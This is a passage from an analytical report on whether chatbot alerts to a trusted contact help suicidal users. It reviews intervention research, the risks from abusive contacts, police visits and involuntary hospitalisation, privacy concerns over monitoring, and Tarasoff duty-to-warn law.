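King, Arango and colleagues (2019), in *Association of the Youth-Nominated Support Team Intervention for Suicidal Adolescents*, later looked up all 448 participants in the national death records. Over 11 to 14 years, 13 people in the usual-treatment group had died, compared with two in the programme group. The death rate was 6.6 times as high without the programme (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 29).

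That would be a remarkable result for a three-month programme, but it rests on 15 deaths. Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for the Youth-Nominated Support Team-Version II Program* (2019) warns that it could be a false positive, because the researchers measured many outcomes and hadn't named deaths as a main outcome in advance. The Suicide Prevention Resource Center, in *Youth-Nominated Support Team Intervention and Long-Term Mortality*, also finds it very difficult to draw conclusions from so few deaths. CrimeSolutions viewed the result more favourably and in 2020 raised the programme's rating from "No Effects" to "Promising".

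Eight of the 13 deaths in the usual-treatment group were drug overdoses, and three were suicides. In the programme group, one person died by suicide and one was the victim of a homicide. The difference in confirmed suicides could easily be due to chance, although some of the overdoses may also have been suicides.

If the programme did save lives, it may have done so by getting teenagers into treatment. In the first year, 12.1% of the programme group received outpatient treatment for drugs or alcohol, compared with 6.0% of the others. The programme group also attended more therapy sessions, an average of 26.2 compared with 22.5. But they had reported more drug and alcohol use from the start, which could explain some of the extra treatment.

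Ana chose her brother, just as the teenagers chose their adults, but almost everything else is different. The adults in the trial already knew about the danger and had discussed it with a professional on an ordinary day. Each teenager had 3.4 of these adults on average, and they kept in touch whether or not there was a crisis. Ana's brother may not have known that she was suicidal until he got the message. A three-month programme that keeps teenagers in treatment could succeed even if a single message at night achieved nothing, and a message could help even if the programme failed.

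### Planning whom to call

Safety planning prepares the person at risk instead of the people around them. The patient writes a short list of steps for the next crisis, usually with a clinician. The plan covers their warning signs, things they can do alone, people and places that could distract them, trusted friends or relatives they can ask for help, professional services, and ways to make their surroundings safer.

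In 2018, Stanley and colleagues published a study of 1,640 patients at nine American emergency departments for veterans. Five departments offered patients a safety plan and follow-up phone calls, and the other four gave usual care. According to *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework*, patients who received the plan and calls were about 45% less likely to show suicidal behaviour over six months, and about twice as likely to attend a mental health appointment, than those who received usual care. *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* calls the study a randomised trial, but it was quasi-experimental, so other differences between the groups may explain some of the gap.

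The wider evidence for adults supports the same conclusion. A meta-analysis by Nuij and colleagues pooled six studies of safety planning-type interventions, with 3,536 participants, and found a 43% lower risk of suicidal behaviour but no effect on suicidal thoughts. In a letter to the journal, the psychiatrist Allan House called this conclusion "too sanguine" (House (2022), in *Safety planning-type interventions for suicide prevention*). He had reason to be cautious. Quinlivan et al. (2025), who reviewed 23 earlier reviews of hospital care for self-harm, reported that four of the six studies had a high risk of bias.

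Other trials tested safety planning as part of a package. One trial with nearly 1,400 suicidal patients in eight emergency departments combined specialised screening, guidance on safety planning and regular phone calls (Brown University, 2017). The risk of a new attempt fell by 20%, and the total number of attempts by 30%. The trial can't show how much of this came from the plan. *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations*, a review from July 2026, found that safety planning generally seemed to work better with follow-up calls and coordinated care than alone.

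The results for younger patients are less encouraging. *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents* (Albaum, Irwin and colleagues, 2025) pooled five studies and found no reduction in suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts or returns to hospital. All five studies involved parents or caregivers in making the safety plan. The studies were few and had a moderate to high risk of bias, so they don't rule out a benefit. But they don't support the assumption that telling a parent is enough to protect a teenager.

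With a safety plan, Ana would decide whether to ring her brother and how much to tell him, and she would have other steps to try if he didn't answer. If OpenAI sends an alert, it contacts her brother first, and he hears about her suicidal thoughts from a company. This research therefore gives more support to ChatGPT's early notice, which encourages Ana to contact him herself, than to the alert that follows it.

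A survey of AI users offers a little more support for that notice. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used a chatbot for emotional support. People whose chatbot more often suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer were more likely to report having contacted someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.0). Suggestions to seek professional or crisis support showed no such link. The survey can't establish that the suggestions caused the contact, since people with good friends may talk about them more, which would give the chatbot more chances to suggest contacting one.

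### Phone calls and postcards

Hospitals also try to prevent further attempts by staying in touch with patients through calls, letters, texts or postcards. This contact looks more like an alert because it is brief and often comes from a distance.

Quinlivan et al. covered 23 reviews, one of which pooled 19 randomised trials with 13,715 people who had attempted suicide for the first time. In that review, brief contact reduced the share who made another attempt by 4 percentage points, or about one person in 25. However, the trials' results varied a lot, and Quinlivan et al. rated the review's quality as critically low, as they did most of the 23. Across the reviews, Quinlivan et al. found the most consistent benefits where contact included safety planning and follow-up, and mixed results where all the contact was remote.

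Individual trials have also had mixed results. *Suicide Prevention and Follow-Up Services*, an older review, describes a French trial in which phone calls after discharge made no significant difference to repeat attempts among 605 patients. A trial of postcards also found no effect, but another in Iran found fewer suicidal thoughts and repeat attempts.

Even the most successful of these trials tested messages from a health service to its own patients, usually after the worst of the crisis had passed. None tested a message to a third person who then had to work out what to do. But the mixed results for remote contact suggest that an alert helps mostly through what the recipient does next, such as the brother sitting with Ana until morning.

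### Choosing someone while thinking clearly

Some people who have been suicidal want a feature like this. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside runs peer support groups for people who have suicidal thoughts or have survived an attempt, and this year she and her colleagues held focus groups with them about chatbots. She told NPR in September that the participants wanted to choose a trusted contact in advance, "while they were thinking clearly", whom they could reach out to when suicidal thoughts became overwhelming. That is closer to a safety plan than to an alert, and it is unclear whether the participants also wanted a company to write to that person for them.

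Whiteside tried ChatGPT's feature and found the steps simple, but she thought they might be harder to follow if she were very upset. This supports Holly Wilcox's advice to offer it before any emergency.

Members of a peer support group have already told other people that they are suicidal. Jennifer Lockman, who runs the suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, expects more reluctance from people who have never told anyone. She told NPR that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe that they are a burden and that others would be better off without them. It is hard to name your brother as a contact if you believe he would be better off without you.

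Varadarajan and colleagues found the same worry among chatbot users. When asked why they had turned to AI instead of a person, 62% said they didn't want to burden or worry someone, which was the most common reason. Only 31% said that professional help was unaffordable, and most were already in therapy or on psychiatric medication. One participant feared being admitted to hospital because nobody else could look after a husband with Alzheimer's. An alert wouldn't solve that problem, and knowing that one could be sent might make this person say less.

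About 40% of the participants said they had nobody they trusted to talk to. Some of them could perhaps still name a contact, but a feature that requires one does not help the rest.

The survey also asked how a chatbot should respond to someone who says they are thinking about killing themselves. Varadarajan and colleagues combined the rankings into a score that is positive if a person prefers crisis resources or a handover to a human, and negative if they want the chatbot to keep engaging. The average was +1.30 among people without suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those with such thoughts, and +0.07 among those with at least two signs of high risk. The people in most danger were therefore roughly indifferent on average, so an operator that designs alerts around the wishes of its average user will overestimate how welcome the alerts are to them. The question didn't ask about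 a friend chosen in advance, whom people may find easier to accept than a stranger.

Feeling like a burden can also be an argument for alerts, because Ana wouldn't have to ask for help. She may also be wrong to think she would burden her brother. Varadarajan and colleagues cite experiments in which people underestimated how willing others were to help and how good helping would make them feel, though those experiments didn't involve suicidal crises, where helping is much harder. But if her brother overlooks the emailed invitation for a week, ChatGPT will prompt Ana to choose someone else, and she may conclude that he didn't want the role.

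Lockman doubts that a chatbot can replace a trained professional in choosing the contact. A professional could ask how Ana's brother reacted the last time she was in trouble, whether he drinks, or if she is afraid of him. Still, Lockman sees the feature as another chance to connect suicidal people with someone who can support them.

### What the contact has to carry

Ana's brother agreed to be her contact, but he may not have imagined reading one night that she has talked about suicide. He rings her and she doesn't answer. She may be asleep or dying, and he has to decide whether to drive across town, wake a neighbour or call emergency services. She may be furious if he sends the police and she is fine, but if he waits and she dies, he may blame himself for the rest of his life, even if he couldn't have saved her. He could feel the same guilt if he slept through the message.

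A contact who receives an alert can't tell how likely the danger is to be real. In the last section's illustrative system with human reviewers, 100 of the 172 alerts sent each week would be false alarms. After two or three false alarms, a contact may stop responding.

Researchers have rarely asked trusted contacts what the role is like. *The experiences of consumers, clinicians and support persons* (O'Connor, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies of how people experience safety planning. Of the 243 participants, 113 were clinicians or other staff and only seven were support persons. The study of parents who received MMGuardian alerts is more relevant, but those parents had chosen the software themselves. A friend who agreed to be a trusted contact months ago may be much less prepared for an alert.

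The staff of the Youth-Nominated Support Team phoned every adult each week, so an adult who was frightened or unsure had someone to ask. OpenAI advises contacts to call a crisis line together with the user, but they can't do that while the user isn't answering. An operator could have a trained employee call the contact soon after the alert. For every million people enrolled, half-hour calls to 172 contacts a week would take 86 hours, the work of two to three full-time employees.

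## What harm can an alert do?

So far, Ana's trusted contact has been a kind brother. Suppose she had named her boyfriend instead, and he started hitting her a few months later.

### A contact who is part of the danger

The message he receives leaves out her conversation, but he would still learn from OpenAI's sample wording that she has talked about suicide with ChatGPT. He could tell her family that she is unstable, or bring up the alert in a dispute over their children. He could also take her phone and read the rest, including anything she has written about him.

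If Ana's trusted contact is a controlling partner, removing him before an alert goes out may not be safe, because OpenAI tells contacts when a user removes them. The choice of contact may also have been his, since he can stand next to her while she fills in the form, and OpenAI has no way of knowing he is there.

Per Capita's *AI's Next Safety Test* argues that recent chatbot safety improvements focus on inner distress. They do little for people living under coercive control, whose danger comes from someone around them. Teenagers are especially exposed. A girl may be suicidal because of what her father does to her, and he may be the only adult linked to her account.

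OpenAI's rules for adults prevent some of this, since users pick their own contact and can remove them. Most people will presumably choose well, and for them an alert may lead to nothing worse than an awkward phone call. But someone who was a good choice at first can later become a bad one, and when ChatGPT warns Ana that it may alert her contact, she is in no state to review her settings.

If Ana has written that she is afraid of her boyfriend, a reviewer could choose not to alert him, as a broker can skip a suspect contact. But OpenAI's description of the review mentions only how serious the danger is, not whether the contact is safe. OpenAI could also ask users once a year whether they still want the same contact, and let them pause alerts without notifying that person.

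### When the police come to the door

OpenAI tells contacts to call emergency services if Ana may be in immediate danger, so a message to her friend can lead to a visit by armed officers even though OpenAI doesn't send the police itself.

In January 2024, Kabira Yakini, a yoga instructor in Louisville, Kentucky, went on Facebook Live to vent. She had been looking for a job for a year, and her teenage son had recently run away. She said she wished that she and her children could leave this earth. Somebody took this to mean that she was about to act, and the police soon came to her door.

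According to MindSite News' *Police Often Use Force on Black People* (2025), Yakini told the officers that she was fine, her sister was on the way, and they would go to hospital together. An officer pushed through the door and threw her to the ground, banging her head, and the police took her to hospital against her will. Louisville has a programme that sends clinicians instead of police, but Yakini later learned that her case hadn't qualified because a third party had made the call. If Ana's brother rang the emergency services after an alert, he would also be a third party.

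MindSite News and journalism students at Northwestern University matched emergency calls about mental health with police records from 16 American cities. They found that officers used non-fatal force in almost 5,000 incidents over roughly a decade, or 78 incidents for every person in a mental health crisis whom the police killed. Some departments count handcuffing as force, so not all of these people were injured. In Chicago, Black people make up 27% of the population but experienced two-thirds of the incidents. Part of that gap may be because most of the calls came from mostly Black neighbourhoods.

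*Mental and behavioral health characteristics among individuals injuriously shot by police* (Ward, Fix and colleagues, 2025) covers the most serious cases. Between 2015 and 2020, American police shot 2,454 people in encounters that involved mental health symptoms or substance use, and 67% of them died. Police were responding to a suicidal or behavioural crisis in 563 of these cases and checking on someone's wellbeing in another 91, which together is about 109 people a year. Most of the 2,454 had threatened or used violence against others, but 10% had shown only suicidal or self-harming behaviour. A clinician or other civilian responder was present at 1% of the shootings.

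Police shootings during wellbeing checks are among the most likely to be fatal, according to *National Burden of Injury and Deaths From Shootings by Police* (2024). The magazine Chatelaine lists two people whom police shot and killed during wellbeing checks in Canada in June 2020: Chantel Moore, 26, in New Brunswick, and Ejaz Choudry, 62, in Ontario.

These figures don't give the risk of a single visit, because they leave out the visits that end with a conversation on the doorstep. If American police made a million such visits a year (an invented number), about one in 9,000 would end in a shooting. Someone who is about to die needs whoever can get there fastest, and in many places that is a police officer. For Ana, a police visit may well be worth the risk. It is harder to justify for someone who was never in danger and could still end up in handcuffs or in hospital.

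### Hospital against the patient's will

Doctors can keep people in hospital against their will if they judge them a danger to themselves or others. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) studies how such a stay affects patients in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Nearly half of the cases began with a report from family or friends, who usually have to call a public hotline. An official approves 84% of the calls, and the police then bring the person to an emergency department. A doctor there can order a stay of up to five days, and does so in 78% of cases. If these rates hold for calls from family and friends, about two in three of their calls end in an involuntary stay.

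Emanuel and colleagues examined 16,630 first-time evaluations of adults under 65 between 2014 and 2023. They used the fact that patients see whichever doctor is free, and that some doctors order a stay much more often than others. Simply comparing the patients who stayed with those who went home would be misleading, because doctors tend to keep the patients they are most worried about.

Suppose two doctors on the same shift each see 100 patients. One sends 93 to the psychiatric ward and the other sends 64, roughly the rates of the strictest and most lenient 5% of doctors in the study. Patients see one doctor or the other by chance, so the two groups should be equally ill on average. If more of the strict doctor's patients later die, the likely cause is the extra 29 hospital stays.

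These extra patients are the people one doctor would keep and another would release. Emanuel and colleagues estimate that these patients make up about 43% of everyone evaluated.

| Outcome within three months, judgement calls only | If released | If hospitalised |
|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Charge for a violent crime | 3.3% | 5.9% |

By these estimates, about three more of every 1,000 patients would die under the strict doctor than under the lenient one. A possible reason, according to the study, is that hospitalised patients in this group earned less afterwards, and more of those who had not recently used a homeless shelter ended up in one. The hospitalised patients were also no better at taking their medication or attending outpatient care.

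The method assumes that strict and lenient doctors differ in no other way that affects the results. Other doctors treat the patients on the ward, which makes this assumption more plausible. But a doctor who sends more people home may also be better at calming them down or arranging help, and this could account for some of the difference.

The result also doesn't cover patients whom every doctor would keep. The accompanying *FAQ about Involuntary Hospitalization* warns against concluding that all involuntary stays do more harm than good. If Ana has a plan for tonight, most doctors would probably keep her, and the study doesn't show that they would be wrong. The study is more relevant to someone like Ben, or to a user who wrote something ambiguous. An operator that lowers its threshold will send more alerts about such people. For them, the study probably understates the total harm, since even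 the patients who went home had already been through a police transport and an evaluation.

### People who stop confiding

Ana can avoid all of these harms by not telling ChatGPT that she is suicidal, but she would then lose whatever good the conversation might do. NPR reported that Sophie Rottenberg told nobody but ChatGPT. For someone like her, the alternative to confiding in a chatbot may be telling no one.

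In a Leger poll from August 2025, 83% of Canadians said they were worried about privacy when it came to AI. But many of them presumably use chatbots anyway, so the poll doesn't show how many withhold information when they do.

Some experts believe that the fear of force keeps people from seeking help. Amy Watson, a professor of social work at Wayne State University in Detroit, told MindSite News that people delay asking for help until their situation is dire, in the hope of avoiding the police. In 2017 Dainius Pūras, then the UN's special rapporteur on the right to health, said that involuntary treatment had made many people "fearful of seeking help" from mental health services. Neither gave a figure that an operator could use, and both were talking about police or hospitals, not a friend whom the user has chosen.

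Most participants in the Sona study who reported such thoughts on a questionnaire probably never mentioned them to the chatbot, but the numbers don't show why. Some may have feared a call from a clinician, and others may have wanted to talk about something else.

It is hard to measure how many people stay silent because they fear an alert, since they leave no record. A crisis line that sometimes sends the police can count its callers, but not the people who decided against calling. A school can count alerts from its laptops, but it can't see what students who know about the monitoring may type on their own phones instead. Laws that require therapists to report threats raise the same concern, but researchers have at least been able to study homicide rates under those laws.

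An operator could run a better test by explaining the alert feature to a random half of new users in the first month and to the other half in the second. It could then compare how often each group mentions suicide during the first month. It could also check what users write after they are told that their contact may hear from the company. If many immediately take back what they said, some may have been joking, but others may be trying to stop the alert.

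Alerts could do more harm than good if the prospect of one stops enough people from confiding in an assistant. Suppose that 1,000 people who would otherwise attempt suicide confide in an assistant, that its replies alone prevent 100 of the attempts, and that alerts prevent another 90. If people who stay silent get no help at all, alerts still do more good than harm unless about 47% of the 1,000 stay silent. The limit is lower when alerts are less effective. If they prevent only 18 more attempts, it drops to about 15%.

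Trusted Contact is optional for adults, which should limit the damage, since anyone who dislikes the idea can leave it off and keep talking. But this only helps if users know that nobody will get a message about them while Trusted Contact is off. Someone who has read that OpenAI reports users to the police may not know that the company said it didn't do this for self-harm.

### Reading everyone's conversations

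To send an alert about Ana, OpenAI has to scan her messages and let an employee read some of them. One reviewer felt "like she read people’s diaries for a living", according to the Pulitzer Center.

The Canadian law professor Michael Geist argued against having chatbots report users to the police after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. An 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself. *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears* (Osman, 2026) reports that OpenAI had flagged her messages to ChatGPT the previous June. Its staff saw no credible and immediate threat and didn't contact the police until after the attack. Canadian ministers then demanded details of OpenAI's safety rules and threatened to legislate.

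Geist argues in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* that a chat with an assistant is much like a text message, an email or a search query. Only the user and the company can see it, so it can't spread harmful content to an audience. Canada's proposed Online Harms Act, which lapsed in 2025, had exempted private messages for this reason. It also didn't require companies to search for harmful content, with a narrow exception for child sexual abuse material. A company can't report dangerous chats without looking for them, so a reporting rule would make companies monitor the kind of private conversation that the bill had exempted.

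Geist also recalls that critics of an earlier Canadian proposal, from 2021, warned that it would lead companies to report too much. Companies have a reason to do so, because overlooking a future killer may bring lawsuits and criticism from ministers, while reporting a harmless user may lose them only a customer. In *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 259*, Geist says he would prefer an AI Transparency Act, which would make companies disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them.

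Taylor Owen of McGill University, who advises the Canadian government on online safety, accepts that the privacy concerns are legitimate, but he told Osman that companies already monitor these conversations "in the absence of regulation." He is right, and the monitoring extends beyond dangerous chats. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) revealed that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read users' conversations and rate ChatGPT's replies. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

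An alert can still do harm. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information before they read anything, though some gets through. But an alert has to be tied to Ana's account and her brother's phone number. Someone might accept a stranger reading an anonymous chat to improve ChatGPT and still object to a company using her chat to intervene in her life.

Geist's comparison with email also has a weakness. An email provider only delivers messages, but ChatGPT answers them, and a bad answer can make a crisis worse. OpenAI therefore has a good reason to check some conversations even if it never tells anyone about them.

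Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, is more worried about later government demands for personal information. She told Osman that once governments have the power to make such demands, they will always find a reason to use it. A classifier that finds suicidal users could, with different training examples, find people planning a protest.

OpenAI is also finding new uses for its monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes a post from 30 October in which OpenAI announced that when a user's recent chats showed warning signs of violence, ChatGPT would be more careful with information they could misuse. The company also reported making more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, or about two a day. The post gives no breakdown, so the public can't tell how many of the people referred were dangerous.

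At least one earlier report led to a conviction. In March, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI told the FBI, and the police arrested him, according to 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*. He had claimed to own several guns, though his lawyer later said he had none. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. Nobody can know whether he would have carried out the threat, but he had named a victim and a deadline, and it is hard to argue that OpenAI should not have reported him.

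Such cases support reporting under a strict threshold. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, holds a similar view. She wants the law to cover AI platforms but thinks the government would have to define the threshold very narrowly. The Conservative MP Michelle Rempel Garner has proposed that a judge should decide whether anyone may access personal information. That could work for a threat that builds over weeks, but it would probably be too slow for one expected the same night.

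### The fourth alert

Ana's brother has received three alerts about her this year. Each time, he called her and she told him she was fine. When the fourth arrives during a meeting, he decides to call her after work.

A contact who has received several false alerts has reason to wait before acting on the next one. If 42% of alerts are correct, as in the earlier example with human reviewers, and each alert is independent of the others, the first three will all be false for about one contact in five. If only 7% are correct, that rises to four in five. OpenAI is honest to warn that an alert may be wrong, but the warning gives a tired contact another reason to wait.

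But ignoring the fourth alert could be a serious mistake. Four alerts may mean that Ana often talks about suicide, which would make her more likely to be in danger than someone with one alert. Some of the earlier alerts may also have been correct. She might have told her brother she was fine because she was ashamed, or because his call had helped and she didn't want to explain. Since he knows only what she tells him, he may think the alerts are less reliable than they are.

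An operator could limit alerts to one per topic, as ChatGPT seemed to do in the Youth AI Safety Institute's August test. That would spare a parent repeated messages, but the parent might not hear if the child's condition got worse a month later.

More informative messages might work better. OpenAI's sample message doesn't say whether the danger seems greater than last time. An alert could say "this is more serious than the message you received in May" without quoting anything Ana wrote, and that would give her brother a reason to leave the meeting. It would reveal slightly more about her, so she should be able to choose that option when she signs up.

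### A friend, a parent or the police

The same conversation can lead to very different harms depending on who hears about it.

| Harm | Chosen friend | Parent of a teenager | Police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Small, if the user chose freely and still trusts the friend | Severe if the parent is abusive or hostile | An arrest can cost someone their job |
| Force | Mainly if the friend calls for help | The same, plus a violent parent's own reaction | Possible from the first visit |
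| Silence | Users who dislike alerts can leave them off | Teenagers may switch to an account their parents don't know about | Could affect anyone who hears about the reports |
| Surveillance | An operator could scan only enrolled users | An operator could scan only linked accounts | Requires scanning everyone |
| Ignored alerts | Likely if false alarms keep coming | Probably less likely, if parent and child live together | Likely if operators send too many weak reports |

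For an adult like Ana, a friend she has chosen is usually the safest recipient, but may also be the easiest to wear out. Parents vary more, because a loving mother may be the best person to tell and an abusive one the worst. An operator that knows only that two accounts are linked can't distinguish between them.

The police can do Ana the most harm, and her brother may be able to do most of what she needs without them. Carl's case is different because he has threatened a former partner. A mistaken report could bring armed officers to his door, or he could lose his job over it, as the Florida analyst did over his arrest. But if the threat is real and nobody reports it, the former partner bears all the risk.

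## What does duty-to-warn law require of therapists?

If Carl told a psychotherapist that he meant to hurt his former partner, the therapist might be legally obliged to act. In many American states, a victim or the victim's family can sue a therapist who knew of such a threat and did nothing. The rule grew out of a 1969 killing in Berkeley, California.

### Poddar's threat

Prosenjit Poddar was a graduate student in therapy with Lawrence Moore, a psychologist at the University of California's hospital in Berkeley. According to the complaint summarised in the California Supreme Court's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), Poddar told Moore in August that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He didn't name her, but Moore could easily have worked out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff.

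Moore thought Poddar should be in a mental hospital for observation. Two psychiatrists agreed, and Moore asked the campus police for help. Officers took Poddar into custody, found him rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. The director of the psychiatry department then asked the police to return Moore's letter, ordered staff to destroy the copies and Moore's notes, and stopped further attempts to detain Poddar.

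Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar stopped going to therapy and persuaded her brother to share an apartment with him near her home. On 27 October, shortly after her return, he went to her house and killed her.

Her parents sued the university, the therapists and the police. The trial court dismissed the case, so California's highest court had to decide only whether the law allowed such a claim, and it assumed the parents' account was true. The parties later settled, and no jury decided whether the therapists had been careless.

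### From a warning to reasonable care

In the first of its two rulings on *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determined, or should have determined, that a warning was essential to avert danger had a legal duty to give it. The court based this duty mainly on the therapists' relationship with Poddar. It added that their "bungled attempt" to confine him might have made him more dangerous by discouraging him from further therapy, an early version of the concern that a police visit can drive people away from help.

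The court reheard the case and replaced this ruling in July 1976. Therapists now had to use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, this could require warning the victim or someone likely to alert them, notifying the police, or taking other steps.

A phone call to Tarasoff would have met the obligation under the first ruling, but under the second, a call might be neither sufficient nor necessary. If Carl's therapist can persuade him to go into hospital tonight, that could protect the former partner better than a call that leads to a confrontation.

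### How the court got there

The 1976 opinion moves from a general rule that would have defeated the parents' claim to an exception that saved it:

1. *No general duty.* People usually have no legal duty to control someone else's behaviour or to warn those he endangers. A stranger who overheard Carl's threat on a train could say nothing.
2. *The special relationship.* The law makes an exception for someone who has a special relationship with either the dangerous person or the potential victim. The therapists had no tie to Tarasoff, but Poddar was their patient, and the court held that this was enough. It pointed to older cases in which doctors were liable for failing to warn a patient's family about a contagious disease.
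3. *Foreseeability.* In deciding whether a duty exists, courts weigh how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to it, and what burden a duty would impose. The court called foreseeability the most important consideration. According to the complaint, Moore had foreseen exactly what happened.
4. *Fallible predictions.* The American Psychiatric Association argued that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The court replied that a therapist needs only the skill ordinary in the profession, and that a mistake visible in hindsight doesn't prove negligence. It accepted unnecessary warnings as "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives they might save.
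5. *Confidentiality.* The court agreed that patients need privacy and that therapists shouldn't routinely report threats, since patients carry out few of them. A therapist may disclose a confidence only when this is necessary to avert danger to others, and must do so discreetly. But beyond that point, "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins."

The fourth step has the same form as the earlier rule for deciding when an alert is worth sending. The court valued a correct warning very highly and called the harm of a mistaken one "uncertain and conjectural". If a warning can get someone arrested or fired, the court seems to have been too confident in describing the harm that way.

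The therapists could be sued for failing to protect Tarasoff, even Moore, who had done more than anyone else to stop Poddar. A state immunity law did shield them from claims that they should have confined Poddar. The police had held Poddar and let him go, but they could not be sued because they had no special relationship with him or Tarasoff and therefore no duty to warn.

Justice Stanley Mosk agreed with the result only because these therapists had actually predicted violence. He doubted that the law should require more than a call to the police. He also rejected liability for therapists who "should have" foreseen an attack, because he thought it would lead into "the wonderland of clairvoyance".

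### "A net increase in violence"

Justice William Clark, joined by one colleague, thought the duty would lead to deaths. He gave three reasons why treatment depends on confidentiality. Some people won't see a therapist if they think the therapist may reveal what they say. Others will come but hold back what matters most. Even when patients speak openly, therapy depends in large part on their trust in the therapist, so a warning can undo the treatment.

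Clark also expected therapists to protect themselves from lawsuits by warning too often or hospitalizing too many patients. Many patients voice threats and very few act on them, but a therapist who guesses wrong about one of them could be sued. Clark cited an estimate that psychiatric institutions already held as many as 20 harmless people for every one who would commit a violent act.

Clark believed that some patients who would have stayed peaceful under treatment would become violent without it. Neither he nor the majority had figures to show whether warnings prevent more deaths than they cause.

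He also argued that California's law on psychiatric commitment required confidentiality, and that its listed exceptions didn't include warning a threatened private citizen. The majority answered that the law didn't cover Poddar's treatment.

### Which victims, and whose word?

The therapists in *Tarasoff* could identify the person Poddar threatened, which made the case easier in one respect. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the county released a violent juvenile offender on temporary leave although he had said he would kill a young child in the neighbourhood. Within 24 hours he killed a neighbour's child. California's highest court found no duty to warn the police, the offender's mother or local parents, because the victim belonged to what it called "a large amorphous public group of potential targets" (Kuszler and Price, *Volk v. DeMeerleer Study*, 2018).

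The result is hard to accept, because parents who had known might have kept their children indoors. But the court reasoned that a named person who is warned knows what to look out for, while people across a whole district would soon ignore warnings about every offender on leave.

California's legislature enacted a similar limit in 1985. A therapist can be liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. This largely gave Mosk what he had asked for, since therapists could no longer be held liable for overlooking a danger that the patient never expressed.

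In *Ewing v. Goldstein* (2004), a California appeals court held that a threat can count as the patient's own communication when a close relative reports it to the therapist to help with the patient's treatment. A man had told his father that he was thinking of harming his former girlfriend's new boyfriend. The father told the therapist, David Goldstein, who helped get the man into hospital. The hospital soon discharged him, and the next day he killed the boyfriend and himself. The court rejected Goldstein's argument that his patient had never communicated a threat to him.

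In 2013 California removed the words "duty to warn" from the statute and kept only a duty to protect. The legislature declared that the change was not substantive. *No duty to warn in California* (2014) explains that a therapist who makes reasonable efforts to warn both the victim and the police has a safe harbor from liability. A therapist who thinks a warning would inflame the patient can protect the victim in another way, and is liable only if that choice was negligent.

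Therapists seem to have improvised even when the statute was narrower. *Management of Threats of Violence Under California's Duty-to-Protect Statute* (1998) examined threats that had led to notifications and found that clinicians rarely followed the law's steps. Patients most often threatened their own relatives, so the relative a therapist would naturally call for help may be the person in danger.

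### The psychiatrist who heard no threat

Washington State took the opposite approach. The psychiatrist Howard Ashby treated Jan DeMeerleer, who had bipolar disorder, as an outpatient for nine years. DeMeerleer sometimes spoke of suicidal and homicidal thoughts but never named the people he later attacked. At their last meeting, in April 2010, he said he had suicidal thoughts when depressed but wouldn't act on them. Ashby noted that this was "not a real clinical problem" and continued the medication. In July, soon after his girlfriend, Rebecca Schiering, ended their relationship, DeMeerleer killed her and her nine-year-old son, tried to kill another of her sons, and took his own life.

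In *Volk v. DeMeerleer*, decided in December 2016, Ashby argued that he could have warned nobody because his patient had not threatened an identifiable victim. The Washington Supreme Court held that he still owed reasonable care to anyone the patient might foreseeably harm, and that a jury should decide whether Schiering and her children were foreseeable victims.

The judges didn't find that Ashby had been negligent, and the evidence was mixed. A forensic psychiatrist hired by the victims' family thought Ashby should have asked more about DeMeerleer's suicidal thoughts and scheduled follow-up appointments, which might have revealed the danger. Friends and relatives who had seen DeMeerleer in his last days said they hadn't suspected anything.

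If someone like Ben grows steadily more unwell without threatening anybody, his therapist would have no duty to strangers under California's statute. *Volk* might require the therapist to ask harder questions and see him more often, because careful treatment can protect people whom nobody can yet identify.

Washington's legislature commissioned Kuszler and Price's study to find out how the ruling was affecting mental health care. In their survey, 70% of providers were considering changes to limit their liability, and half had already made some, including screening out patients who seemed high-risk and turning to the police more often. Malpractice insurers reported no increase in claims. The providers may have exaggerated because they had an interest in a narrower rule, but their answers match Clark's fear that the most dangerous patients would be turned away.

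### Duty, permission or neither

At first, many observers took *Tarasoff* for an aberration that other states were unlikely to follow, according to Buckner and Firestone (2000), in *Where the Public Peril Begins*. Most states did follow it in some form. In April 2026, Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counted 29 states with a mandatory duty to warn or protect, 17 with permissive disclosure and four with neither. Earlier counts were different:

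| Count | Mandatory duty | Permission only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griffin Edwards, 2012 | 33 | 11 | 6 |
| Kuszler and Price, December 2017, including Washington, D.C. | 34 | 9 | 8 |
| Lior, April 2026 | 29 | 17 | 4 |

Some states have changed their laws, but much of the disagreement probably comes from how each author classified unclear laws. For example, a state may have a statute that permits disclosure and a court ruling that sometimes requires it. Nineteen states in Kuszler and Price's survey used both "duty to warn" and "duty to protect", often without distinguishing them.

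Suppose Carl makes his threat to a therapist in one of three states:

- In California, the therapist has a duty to protect the former partner, and gains immunity by making reasonable efforts to warn both the partner and the police.
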